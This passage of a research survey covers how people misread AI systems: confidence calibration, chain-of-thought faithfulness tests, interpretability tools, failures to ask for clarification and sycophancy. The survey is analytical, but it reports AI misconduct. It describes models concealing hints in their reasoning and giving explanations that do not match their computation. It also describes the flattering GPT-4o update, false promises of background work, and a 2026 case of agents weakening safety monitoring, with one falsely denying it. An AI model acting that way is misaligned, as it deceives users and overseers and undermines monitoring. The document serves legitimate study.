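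One way to score such confidence is to pick a right and a wrong answer at random and check which got the higher rating. With random ratings, the right answer would score higher 50 percent of the time. It scored higher 75 to 78 percent of the time on the models' own probabilities, but only 59 or 60 percent of the time on the participants' ratings. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached the participants. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

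In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, people's confidence became a noticeably better guide to whether the answer was right.

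Their answers did not improve, though. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right less often than the model had been. Honest wording would help most where a doubtful reader can look the answer up or ask someone else.

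### Right predictions from a wrong idea

People also have to guess what an AI system will choose when there is no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared people's own choices in a series of decision problems with their predictions of an AI's choices. People tended to expect the AI to choose as they would. In a further experiment, 300 people predicted other people's choices. They relied on their own choices to a similar extent, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate. People's own choices are a better guide when the other party is like them. The Europeans Bohannan described made a similar mistake when they assessed African politics in terms of their own.

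People can also predict a system's behaviour well without understanding it. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people to predict what various algorithms would do and compared their ideas of each algorithm with what it was designed to do. Those whose ideas matched completely predicted correctly 97.5 percent of the time. But about 100 participants (8 percent) got at least 80 percent of their predictions right with an idea that matched poorly or not at all. Only 133 people had an idea that matched well, so at least four in ten of the good predictors were largely wrong about why the algorithm behaved as it did, much like the players in a self-confirming equilibrium.

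Whether people found the right idea depended heavily on the algorithm. Among people who had an algorithm that Popowski et al. call available, compact and aligned, 61 percent formed an idea that matched it well, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the others. A language model with billions of parameters is not compact, although a simple rule may still describe some of its behaviour.

### Hints that models do not mention

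A chain of thought seems to let the reader see how the model reached its answer without this guesswork. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the estimate was 16 of 42.

To test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what caused its answer, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they take the hint to be the cause and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

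Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the model's size. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39 percent in the earlier study to 74.8 percent in Young's. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a more generous definition of acknowledgement, so a model does not have one fixed rate of faithfulness.

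Young scored the responses in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning had depended on the hint. The second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", then passed only the unclear cases to three other AI judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the AI judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
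| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention the opinion, then give other reasons for the same answer, so that the reader thinks those reasons decided it. The word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence on the opinion might not. By the stricter method, the models acknowledged social pressure less often than a stolen answer, so a reader is less likely to learn about the kind of influence that ordinary users exert all the time.

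Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the hint may be missing simply because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it.

Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that, on ordinary questions, models took plainly illogical shortcuts or gave reasons that concealed a systematic bias. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often than others.

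Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. A model does many calculations at once, and a few sentences cannot include them all. They tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 percent of cases. Then they drew up to 16 chains of thought for each question instead of one. The chance that at least one chain mentioned the professor hint rose to nearly 90 percent for the Gemma model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. Drawing more chains made little difference for hints in hidden data or in marks on the page.

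They also replaced whole chains of thought with three dots. In some cases the model then changed its answer, so the text had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint. These are good reasons not to dismiss such text. But a user normally reads one chain of thought, not 16, and text that affects the answer can still mislead the user about what first led the model to that answer.

### Whether readers can follow the steps

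Unlike the hint tests, which check what a model wrote, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how people interpret it in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. From chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for easy school mathematics problems, they deleted one sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, picking in each the one sentence out of four whose removal had changed a given later sentence.

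In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four candidates, the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers removed it, the model started that part of its reasoning differently. Many readers would probably pick another candidate, the model's earlier summary of the problem, because it included the length of a sprint. But without the summary, the model could still get the length from the question.

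Readers answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, against 25 percent expected by chance, and nobody reached 50 percent. Readers did better with DeepSeek-R1, at 37.8 percent, and worse than chance with Qwen-3, at 20.9 percent. Neither a scientific education nor frequent use of AI helped. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of readers chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40 percent of the time, so agreement among readers was poor evidence that they had understood the text.

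Levy and colleagues see a profound disconnect between readers and models. Their test shows that readers cannot tell what shapes the next sentence, but not that they are as wrong about what determines the answer. Removing "let me break this down" might change how the model starts without changing its answer.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer directly. They stopped a model just before a step, had it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. Then they did the same from just after the step. If *V* is the chance before the step and *Q* the chance after it, the importance of the step is

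*A* = *Q* − *V*

In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which did not change its chance of reaching the final answer. When it later wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", the chance rose from about 52 to about 94 percent. Both remarks look like ordinary self-checking, though a reader might have guessed that the second mattered more because it is more specific.

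Du and colleagues then asked AI models to pick out the important steps from the text. The better models somewhat outperformed a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. Extra training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. So Levy's result does not come only from using human readers, or from measuring the next sentence instead of the answer. However, Du and colleagues used small Qwen3 models, and the largest current models could differ.

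They also found that steps seldom mattered on easy problems, where the model was often likely to get the right answer from the start. On hard competition problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that clearly mattered. Levy and colleagues had chosen easy problems so that readers could follow the mathematics, but this choice may also have made the readers' task harder.

Other recent papers report similar results. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that the links the wording suggests between reasoning steps did not match a measure of how much one step affects another inside the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites studies of maze planning and question answering in which models reached correct answers after reasoning that made no sense.

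Readers are much better at finding mistakes in the text. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested several formats for presenting reasoning. In one format, readers located a planted error with 95.5 percent accuracy and wrongly objected to 7.7 percent of correct texts. Clearer structure also helped them see where the reasoning changed direction, but they still disagreed about which steps mattered. A reader can check an argument for mistakes without knowing whether the model relied on it, just as a Spanish judge could check a Nahua will without knowing why so many witnesses had signed.

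### Where reasoning text is informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks that many people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint tests. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything, so the hint need not appear in the text. But if the hint is itself a problem that the model cannot solve without writing, some of its working has to appear in the text.

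METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics questions they could not solve on their own, along with hints of varying difficulty. One hint gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers, which the models were unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant they had used the hint.

In 21,272 responses where the models had to reason in writing to use the hint, METR found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps from it to the answer. This standard is looser than Young's. A model that wrote out the calculation would pass even if it claimed to have seen it in a dream. The reader would learn how the model got the number, but not where the calculation came from.

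An AI detector, OpenAI's o3, then read the chains of thought without seeing the hints. It recognised 99.3 percent of the responses that had used a hint and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that had not. These rates are good, but the reliability of a warning also depends on how common the behaviour is. If one response in 100 used a hint, about four in five warnings would be false alarms, because the detector would wrongly flag about four of the other 99 responses. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the hints, which they otherwise mostly ignored.

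The result is more reassuring about long calculations and elaborate plans than about simple habits. Whatever causes the agent to ask before every deletion, it wouldn't need written reasoning to do so, so its chain of thought might not reveal the cause.

Self-explanations can also help with prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one AI model answered a question and explained its answer, and a second model used the explanation to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations helped for every model the researchers evaluated. The researchers also found that models gained from access to their own workings, which suggests the explanations contain something an outsider could not have supplied. Explanations can therefore be better than none even if they often leave out a decisive hint.

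*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness results. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but they use different methods. A common standard seems feasible, since outside researchers have compared 18 leading models on a single test.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's account of its own method with the computation inside it. A language model produces large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can identify features, which are patterns in these activations that correspond to concepts, and trace how some features affect others. Anthropic used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

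The computation followed two routes at once, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. Suppose the estimate puts the sum from 88 to 97. Since 6 plus 9 is 15, the sum must end in 5, and the only number in that range that does is 95. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate can be fairly rough as long as the range includes the right answer.

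When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without such help. If so, Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately, and training never required its explanation to match the method it used.

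Both methods give 95, so a user could not tell from the correct answer which one Claude had used. Claude's explanation also described a correct way to add 36 and 59, so a user who checked it would find no mistake. The user would take a familiar result for a sign of a familiar method, as the Spanish officials did in Lockhart's double mistaken identity. The user could have learned more from wrong answers. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, not 105. Combining the right last digit with an estimate that was too high could give 105. A model that is better at addition makes fewer such errors, so users have fewer clues to its method.

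The difference is harmless for a two-digit sum. It would matter to someone who concluded from the explanation that Claude could add numbers of any length without writing out the steps, because carrying works for any length, while a rough estimate has to become more precise as the numbers get longer. If the model wrote out the columns, it could use each written digit in the next step, and METR considers this situation the most informative.

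Anthropic found other cases where Claude's account of its reasoning did not match its computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the intermediate step it described, but when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation they found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

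Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. It is therefore stronger evidence that the two routes for addition exist than that nothing in the model resembles carrying. Researchers can be more confident when they change a feature and the output changes as they expected. In a poem where Claude was going to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", and Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

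### New words for machine concepts

Even the phrase "estimated the size of the sum" applies a human idea to something that may work rather differently. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so human words will often fit badly. They propose inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful new word would be precise enough to be informative but general enough to use in many situations.

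As a demonstration, they taught a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. These results show that a new word can control a model, which is easier than showing that it helps anyone understand one. People also already had the concepts of length and variety.

A follow-up by Hewitt and others, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), came closer to the original aim. The researchers added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the behaviour it was meant to stand for. They then asked the model what the word meant, and tested its description by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word to see whether it produced the same behaviour. Sometimes a word worked as a synonym for the model even though a human reader would see no connection,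 so a person who judged the descriptions by how sensible they sounded would have rejected some that worked.

### Labels for what is inside a model

The opposite mistake is to accept a label because it sounds sensible. Researchers often label a part of a model by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several collections of text. The same part could seem to stand for one simple idea in one collection and a different idea in another. Each label fitted the passages its author had read, so the author could have discovered the problem only by reading a different kind of text.

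Newer tools produce such descriptions automatically. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, each with a short, automatically written label. A natural-language autoencoder is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what a passage made the model being studied represent.

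In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help to explain behaviour. They first had an AI investigator search ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was asked which numbers a function in a short piece of code could return. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said 2 to 9 when the answer was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts. The original names had apparently suggested a range that the arithmetic did not support.

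Other causes were harder to guess. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

The researchers then gave a different AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone. Two other predictors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave similar results. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, without success.

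The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised. At other times they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and overall these effects cancelled out. Their descriptions usually included both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. A description can therefore be right about what a model represents without showing how the model uses it.

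The tools have still helped investigators find hidden quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues note that results from such models may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Their own test was demanding in one respect, because the tools had to add something to what the predictor could already learn from reading the whole conversation. The predictors were AI models, and a human expert might use the same output better or worse.

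They also trained models on the results of these experiments to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts that the training had not covered and on the older tests with planted hints. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

The researchers used the results of the investigator's prompt edits as the correct answers, rather than the investigator's explanations, because they expected many of the explanations to be partly wrong, however convincing they sounded. A full investigation cost only about one or two dollars. They also left out behaviour that seemed to change for no reason, such as a story whose heroine went from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit, because they doubted that any reader could predict it.

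## Misreadings in everyday use of AI

Karvonen and colleagues could edit a prompt and rerun the model to find out what caused its answer. Hardly anyone does this with a chatbot at home or at work, so researchers look for signs of misreadings there, such as a user repeatedly rewording the same request or a company withdrawing a product and explaining why.

### Who asks what was meant

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of English conversations. The first, WildChat, contains chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The second came from Bing Chat, a chatbot with millions of users. In the third, MultiWOZ, both sides were people, one of whom played an assistant helping with tasks such as finding a restaurant.

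The researchers sorted messages by their role in establishing common ground. Some move the conversation forward, for example with a follow-up question. Others address uncertainty, either by asking for clarification or by giving more than the user asked for, which covers several possible meanings. A third group responds to a failure, as when a user corrects the assistant or rewords a request. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those that three of the researchers assigned by hand to a small sample.

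| | With an AI system | With a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that correct the assistant or reword a request | 23% | 7% |
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants' turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| Users' follow-up questions for each one from the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, but the humans in that comparison are the models' own users. The people who played assistants asked for clarification no more often than the models did, though their tasks were simpler. The models differ from human assistants much more in how rarely they ask follow-up questions and how often they write too much.

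A long answer can be a fair substitute for a clarifying question, because the user can skip the parts that don't apply. This works less well when the answer is code the user will run. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT conversation in which a user asked for an Excel macro to delete data under certain conditions. It was unclear whether the user wanted to delete some cells or whole rows. Without asking or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user discovered the misunderstanding only after losing the data.

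A 2024 study led by Shaikh compared dialogue generated by language models with human conversations. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) report in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* that the models were 77.5 percent less likely than people to include grounding acts, which speakers use to establish that they understand each other.

People who help each other by text also often misunderstand each other. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 chats in which users of the Ubuntu operating system helped one another, and reports disruptions caused by mismatched assumptions in 61 percent of them. The researchers deliberately picked more of the longer chats, where such disruptions are more likely. In one chat, a helper told someone to try a command, and that person thought "try" was part of the command. An error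 message exposed the mistake seven messages later. Disruptions occurred in 53 percent of the chats that solved the problem and 64 percent of those that made no progress, but with about 60 chats in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the AI conversations, one failure often followed another. In WildChat, 12 percent of user turns at the start of a conversation dealt with a failure, compared with 30 percent of turns right after another such turn. In Bing Chat, the share rose from 8 to 32 percent. Sometimes the assistant repeats its mistake. Sheahan describes a user who had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and stuck to its answer each time the user questioned it. But a difficult task, or a user who writes unclear requests, would also produce several failures in a row without one causing the next.

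### A test of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from a user's message alone what the user would do next, and kept the messages for which its prediction was correct and confident. A system passes by asking for clarification if the user had gone on to correct or clarify something, by asking a follow-up question if the user had built on the answer, and by just answering in all other cases. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification, but a request to convert one type of code into another does not.

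Seven systems from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 percent. Choosing at random among the three responses would get 33 percent. The seven did worse because they nearly always just answered. They passed 96 percent of the tasks where answering was the right response and 2 percent of the others.

These scores show how rarely the systems asked, but not how often asking would have been better. The messages counted as needing clarification include "What causes tailbone pain?", although many people would be content with a list of common causes. When the researchers used their predictions to tell a small Llama model when to ask, its score rose to 54 percent. But they had chosen the test messages with a predictor of the same kind, which gave the method an advantage it would not have with ordinary users. On ordinary messages, the predictor was only somewhat better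 than guessing.

Coding agents now ask for clarification more often. Anthropic found that its agent Claude Code did so in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to Cosmic JS. The 16.4 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 2 percent in the chat logs, because an agent partway through a long job has more to ask about. It also covers only the ambiguities that the system detected.

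### Questions with a false premise

A question can contain a belief that the user never states. Anyone who asks how old the king of France is assumes that France has one. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether language models correct such beliefs, using 147 positions that German parties had taken before the 2024 European election. They asked each model directly whether a party held a position. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, which it did not.

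GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41 percent of its answers to loaded questions and rejected it in 38 percent. The rest were too vague to classify. Two much smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected the premise in only 10 percent and 21 percent of their answers, respectively.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Even on positions where GPT-4o had answered every direct question correctly, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts for only 53 percent of the loaded questions. When it didn't reject the premise, the user would see an answer that seemed to share their belief, although GPT-4o would have denied it if asked directly. Anyone could create this diverging case in a few seconds by asking the direct question, but a user who is sure of the premise has no reason to ask it.

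Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people avoid open disagreement to spare each other embarrassment. GPT-4o answered 90 percent of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes and 64 percent when it was no. That gap fits their comparison, but it would fit equally well if the model had learned to say yes too often. All three models date from 2024, and more recent ones may correct users more readily.

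### Working without seeing the result

Some tasks depend on common ground much more than a question about party politics does. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. The helper could see a target pattern of four pieces. The worker had 24 similar-looking pieces and had to recreate the pattern from the helper's directions. Half of the participants were helpers and half were workers, with GPT-4.1 in the other role. In half of the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's progress after each message.

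Pairs with GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress. In earlier experiments with two people, pairs without a shared view compensated by describing more and asking for clarification more often. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words with or without the shared view. Without it, they made fewer clarifications and corrections and mostly accepted what the other had written, so they checked less in the condition where they made more mistakes. When one worker asked whether a piece was in the right place, GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see the worker's progress and went on to the next piece.

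Neither condition produced clear improvement over four puzzles, even though the same pieces recurred. People did adapt to the model. Its messages included identification numbers for the pieces, which the helper could not see on the pieces themselves, and some people started giving directions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The model adapted less. One participant asked it to place a striped piece and then rotate the piece 90 degrees, and had to ask for the same rotation again in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues treat this as a forgotten correction, though the pattern had changed and the piece might have needed a different position.

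The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and it tested one model that is now well behind the best. Still, it suggests that showing a picture of the result is a simple remedy for misunderstandings in joint work, since the picture exposed errors that neither partner asked about.

### Fewer questions about finished work

Users can often see what an AI system has made, but they don't necessarily examine it. Anthropic (2026) looked at 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced something like a document or a working program. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to state their goal clearly, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask for the model's reasoning.

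Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking, but notes that users may check it outside the conversation, for instance by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. Conversation logs can't show whether users checked the work, because they record only what users typed. A user who leaves after the first answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

Experience also seems to change how people supervise agents. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's data, writes that new users approve each step, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when something goes wrong. The second approach saves a lot of time, but it depends on users noticing the problem.

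### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, believing the new version was an improvement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's tests of the model's behaviour looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reaction.

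The new version flattered users and also tried to please them in more harmful ways, by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so approval is a workable guide to helpfulness as long as other signals restrain flattery. Once those signals weakened, the answers that pleased people were no longer reliably the ones that helped them.

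The same ratings could not reveal the problem, because people often approve of agreeable answers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

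Three days is fast compared with the fifteen months between the signing of the Treaty of Wuchale and Menelik's protest. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the flattery was easy to notice. A milder version might have passed the same tests and drawn few complaints. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while before the update.

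The episode resembles the trap that Xu and colleagues describe, in which an agent keeps flattering because flattery wins approval. Here, though, OpenAI made the mistake about approval, and it could correct that mistake because it also had other kinds of evidence.

### A promise and a permission

Sheahan's examples include a user who asked ChatGPT for a piece of work, which it repeatedly promised to have ready by a certain time. The user believed that it was working in the background, which it could not do. ChatGPT would have been silent during the wait whether or not it was working, so the difference would show only when the work was due. After several hours the user complained and asked where the work was, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that it could not do what it had promised.

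In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents had taken routine instructions, meant for the coding job at hand, as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring alone. OpenAI dates one case to 3 October, discovered the other on 6 October, and published its account on 20 October.

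The false denial matters because people usually clear up misunderstandings by asking. Someone who doubted this agent and asked it directly would have come away reassured. OpenAI says the behaviour may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but this is unverified, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

### Which cases come to light

Sheahan found her examples by having AI models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The search sometimes found problems that the users did not seem to have noticed. But because it looked for worsening moods, it would tend to miss misunderstandings that leave everyone content.

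Companies also decide which incidents the public hears about. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects how much each company published more than whose agents behave worse. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

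In September 2026, researchers outside OpenAI, led by the Nightingale Collective, reported about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

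Running two models on the same tasks gives a fairer comparison than counting disclosures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is progress, although the monitoring can flag only behaviour it recognises.

### What people say they believe

Surveys can reach people whose misreadings never lead to a complaint. In 2023, the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience survey of a representative sample of American adults found that about one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and about two thirds rated it above the lowest possible score.

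The two results differ mainly because the surveys count different things. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something would be among the two thirds, but would probably not say in the other survey that sentient AI exists. Both surveys were also done before today's systems came out and hundreds of millions of people started using them.

In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, the more often people used ChatGPT, the more conscious experience they attributed to it. Using it may have changed their minds, or people who already thought of it that way may have enjoyed using it more. We can't tell whether they were mistaken, because there is no agreed test for experience in a machine. By contrast, the user who believed that ChatGPT was working in the background could have found out that it wasn't by waiting a few hours.

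People's survey answers may also be a poor guide to how they treat machines. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which people used the same kinds of tact with robots that they use to spare each other's feelings. Someone can do this out of habit and still sincerely answer that a robot has no feelings.

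## Which features of the historical cases carry over to AI

French commanders on the Great Lakes could rarely force their allies to do anything, while Spanish officials in Mexico often could, yet both dealt for generations with partners they misread. Comparing the cases shows which conditions may have mattered. The comparison leaves out Cook's visit to Hawaii because the visit was short and historians still disagree about what the Hawaiians believed. It includes the Great Lakes twice because Amherst tried to manage without the presents the French had given.

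| Case | Balance of power | What each side wanted | When the readings diverged | Ways to repair a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes under the French | Roughly even | Furs and allies; goods and a mediator | Often, at killings | Councils, presents, covering the dead |
| Great Lakes under Amherst | Amherst thought Britain could compel | Cheap control; presents and trade | When presents stopped | Officials' warnings, which Amherst ignored |
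| Central Mexico | Spaniards much stronger | Tribute and labour; local self-rule | Seldom, when part of a town wanted to leave | Spanish courts |
| Kongo | Kongo governed itself | Trade and converts; literate officials and a royal cult | Over sacred objects, marriage and spirit possession | Local teachers and interpreters |
| Tivland | British much stronger | Taxes and quiet; an outside judge | When chiefs gained too much power | Official studies, new councils |
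| Treaty of Wuchale | Roughly even | Influence; a channel to Europe | When Menelik wrote to Europe himself | Talks, which failed |
| Treaty of Waitangi | Moved towards the Crown | Sovereignty; control of settlers | More often as Crown rule spread | Protest, and a tribunal from 1975 |
| Japan and the Ming | Roughly even | An end to a costly war | When the envoys met Hideyoshi | None that bypassed the negotiators |

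The go-betweens and the endings varied just as much.

| Case | What the go-betweens did | What exposed the difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes under the French | Found acts that both sides could accept | Arguments over killings | Lasted about 75 years |
| Great Lakes under Amherst | One warned him, another hid his orders | The end of the presents | War within three years |
| Central Mexico | Produced papers that suited both sides | Daily contact | Faded over generations |
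| Kongo | Did most of the religious teaching | Beatriz's movement, in part | The religion outlived the alliance |
| Tivland | Gained office and pay from the British view | Movements against chiefs | About half a century, then riots |
| Treaty of Wuchale | Kept the difference quiet | Letters from Berlin and London | War after five years |
| Treaty of Waitangi | Left sovereignty out of the explanation | Life under Crown rule | War, loss of land, later litigation |
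| Japan and the Ming | Hid each side's terms from the other | A blunt request or a faithful translation | A second invasion the next year |

### What goes with lasting and what with breakdown

In every arrangement that lasted for generations, each side got something it wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. Equal power seems to have mattered less in both Tivland and Mexico, though an arrangement backed by force may last only because the weaker side cannot leave.

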